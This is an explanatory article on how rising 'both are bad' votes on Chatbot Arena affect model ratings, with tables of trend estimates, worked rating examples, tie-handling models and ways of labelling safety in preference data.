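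When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often in August as in January, even though the share of both-bad votes rose by about 14 points. The 95% interval for the change in how often they picked the stronger model includes shifts of up to 1.9 points in either direction. The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and then settled about 5 points below where it had started. The trend for the whole period is nearly flat and doesn't show that early drop.

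Ties did not become less common, which is a little surprising. If voters had only raised their threshold for an acceptable answer, some pairs of equally mediocre answers should have moved from "tie" to "both are bad". Perhaps most ties are between answers well above the threshold, such as answers to easy queries that both models handle well. Or some votes that would once have named a winner may have become ties and replaced the ties that were lost.

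The both-bad share of all votes, including those on new models, was about the same in May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), even though models had improved a great deal. A typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month.

Models seem to have improved since then. Gostev looked only at battles between the top 25 models. In these, the both-bad share was 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became available. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the reasoning model o1, and to about 9% in the latest data. Both the models and the prompts changed, so the decline does not show that voters have become easier to please.

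### Prompts, serving, interface and voters

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether something other than pickier voters could explain the rise:

| Votes or comparison used | Monthly change in both-bad votes |
|---|---|
| All fixed pairs | +1.71 |
| Adjusted for the content and length of prompts and conversations | +1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | +1.30 |
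| Frequently recurring prompts | +1.61 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | +1.41 |
| Models with stable answer length | +1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | +2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | +1.03 |
| Same voter over time | +1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The trend is positive in every row, though its size varies. It is weaker on easy prompts, so harder questions may explain part of the rise. The best test would compare votes on identical prompts, but the public log contains no text. The log flags some votes as coming from recurring prompts, but they are too few to settle the question, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way.

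A fixed model can still behave differently if someone changes its settings or system prompt. Such changes often affect the length of its answers. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed a strict test for stable length, and the trend among those eight was about a third smaller than the main estimate. Changes to settings or prompts could therefore account for some of the rise, although the eight models also cover different months and opponents.

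The results for individual voters are the best evidence that people's standards rose. The log identifies voters by network address, so one identifier can stand for a household or an office. Among 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, verdicts became harsher over time, which a change in who was voting could not explain on its own. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. But voters were no harsher right after a battle with a strong model, which suggests that standards rise slowly.

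Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether voters applied a higher threshold or examined answers more closely, and that they do not know which other AI systems the voters had used. The average quality of models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so any other influence that grew steadily over the same months would fit the data equally well. The voters were people who chose to compare chatbots, so the drift in the wider population may be larger or smaller.

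### What more both-bad votes do to ratings

Chen and colleagues do not calculate how the drift affects the gap between two models' ratings, but a made-up example with figures close to theirs can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the stronger of two unchanged models always wins two thirds of decisive votes, ordinary ties stay at 19%, and both-bad votes rise from 17% to 31%. At the 2024 rate, that rise would take a little over seven months.

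| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive votes | 64% | 50% |
| Ordinary ties | 19% | 19% |
| Both-bad votes | 17% | 31% |
| Lead with ties and both-bad votes as half-wins | 75 points | 58 points |
| Lead with ties as half-wins and both-bad votes dropped | 91 points | 86 points |
| Lead on decisive votes alone | 120 points | 120 points |

Counting both-bad votes as half-wins shrinks the lead by almost a quarter, even though voters who pick a winner still prefer the stronger model two times in three. Most of the shrinkage disappears if the evaluator drops both-bad votes and keeps ordinary ties. The lead still falls by five points because ordinary ties become a larger share of the remaining votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a similar effect in real Arena votes, where counting ties as half-votes reduced the margins between closely matched models.

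Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings with and without ties. This is compatible with the example, because correlation ignores scale. If three models have ratings of 1,000, 1,058 and 1,116 under one rule and 1,000, 1,120 and 1,240 under the other, the correlation is exactly 1, although every gap has more than doubled. The correlation would also stay high if a few of the 129 models swapped places with models ranked next to them.

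Gaps across a whole leaderboard need not shrink as voters become pickier, and could even widen, since better models can offset the higher standard. Suppose both-bad votes between leading models fell from 18% to 9%, roughly as Gostev describes, and the votes that were no longer both-bad all became decisive. If ties stayed at 19%, the half-win lead of a model that wins two thirds of decisive votes would grow from 74 to 85 points, even though the model had not improved relative to its opponent.

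### Giving both-bad votes their own probability

Frick and colleagues developed a version of Rao and Kupper's model that treats both-bad votes separately. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a fixed strength of 1 to every battle:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \theta p_j + 1}$$

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + p_i + p_j}$$

An ordinary tie takes the remaining probability, and $\theta$ is again the tie parameter.

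In the extended model, if two language models have strengths of 4 and 2, the chance of a both-bad vote is one in seven. For strengths of 2 and 1, it is one in four. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same win probabilities for both pairs, because one language model is twice as strong as the other in each. A high strength in the extended model means that people both accept a language model's answers and prefer them to others.

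However, the imaginary competitor represents a fixed standard. If voters become pickier, the statistical model can fit the extra both-bad votes only by lowering the estimated strengths of language models that have not changed.

### Unchanged models as a reference

Chen and colleagues propose that evaluation sites keep some unchanged models in circulation to measure this drift. They tested the idea on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. Both-bad votes rose significantly in battles involving 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When they estimated the drift for each model from battles between other models and subtracted it, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month.

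For example, if the share of both-bad votes in a model's battles rises from 15% to 24%, its developer might suspect that an update went wrong. But if the share for pairs of unchanged models rose by 8 points over the same months, the update could account for only the remaining point.

LMArena has held Mixtral 8x7B's rating at a fixed value, but this does not show whether voters still find Mixtral's answers acceptable.

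Chen and colleagues suggest that saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than unchanged models, which still face new prompts. They also recommend publishing the raw share of both-bad votes alongside the adjusted share. A measure of current satisfaction should reflect any increase in what people need from a chatbot.

### A forced choice and a separate question

They also propose asking voters two questions about every comparison: first which answer is better, with no tie option, and then whether the answers are acceptable.

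Market researchers already use this design. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, note that a shopper who chooses "none of these" gives no information about which product is more attractive. They therefore had people choose a product first and then choose again with "none" as an option. Picking "none" had more to do with unattractive products than with a difficult decision, which supports treating a both-bad vote differently from a tie.

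People may also consider different things when answering the two questions. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that respondents considered their budget when asked whether they would buy a product but not when asked which one they preferred. Asking both questions also made the estimates 30% more efficient than asking a single question.

How much a forced choice would help on Arena depends on whether voters have real preferences between bad answers. In the earlier example, if voters prefer the stronger model two times in three even when both answers are bad or roughly equal, its lead would be 120 points before and after the drift, and the change in standards would affect only the answers to the acceptability question. If voters pick at random in those cases, the lead would again shrink from 75 to 58 points, because random picks have the same average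 effect as half-wins.

A forced choice also discards the information that two answers are equally good. An evaluator can recover some of it by asking how strong the preference is. Touvron and colleagues at Meta did this when they collected training data for Llama 2-Chat, requiring people to choose but letting them label the choice "negligibly better" or "unsure". The extra question takes time, though, and Arena's unpaid visitors might cast fewer votes as a result.

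### Two harmful answers and two safe ones

Whether the answers are acceptable matters especially in tests of harmlessness. In an earlier example, two models both refused 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests. If both had instead given dangerous instructions in those 900 cases, and the judge had called them ties, each rule for counting ties would have given the same scores as it did for the refusals.

Some judges' instructions make it impossible to tell from a tie whether both answers were bad or equally good. The harmlessness prompt in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) tells GPT-4 to give a tie if both answers are unsafe, and two equally safe answers would also receive a tie.

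Other evaluators distinguish ties between good answers from ties between bad ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, compared models on 50 malicious instructions using four options: the first answer is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are poor. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic speech in Indian languages, gives raters the same four options. The tie labels show whether tied answers are acceptable, but not which of two bad answers is worse.

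A forced choice without a safety label doesn't show when both answers are unsafe. When Touvron and colleagues collected safety comparisons, people chose the better answer and also recorded which answers were safe. Both were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. Without the label, the data would not have distinguished the unsafe winners, more than a third of the total, from the safe ones.

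Developers who train models on such data can mistake the safer of two unsafe answers for a safe one. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used set of safety comparisons, and it classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one before training their own models.

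Even expert preferences can leave safety unclear. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to choose between medical answers and to rate each one for harmlessness. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on preference but failed 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, failed 7.2%. This comparison is rough because the models did not all answer the same questions. In a subset of about 5,200 votes, the preferred answer was rated less harmless in only 4%, but the two answers had the same rating in another 42%. Preferences alone do not show whether the answers in those pairs were equally safe or equally dangerous.

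People may also find it easier to agree on whether an answer is safe than on which of two answers is safer. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a data set with both kinds of judgment, crowd workers agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe and 60.9% of the time on which was more harmless. Random guessing would give about 50% on either question. But workers who agree with each other at one time could still all change their standards later, so an evaluator comparing safety labels from different years would still need some of the same answers in each year as a reference.
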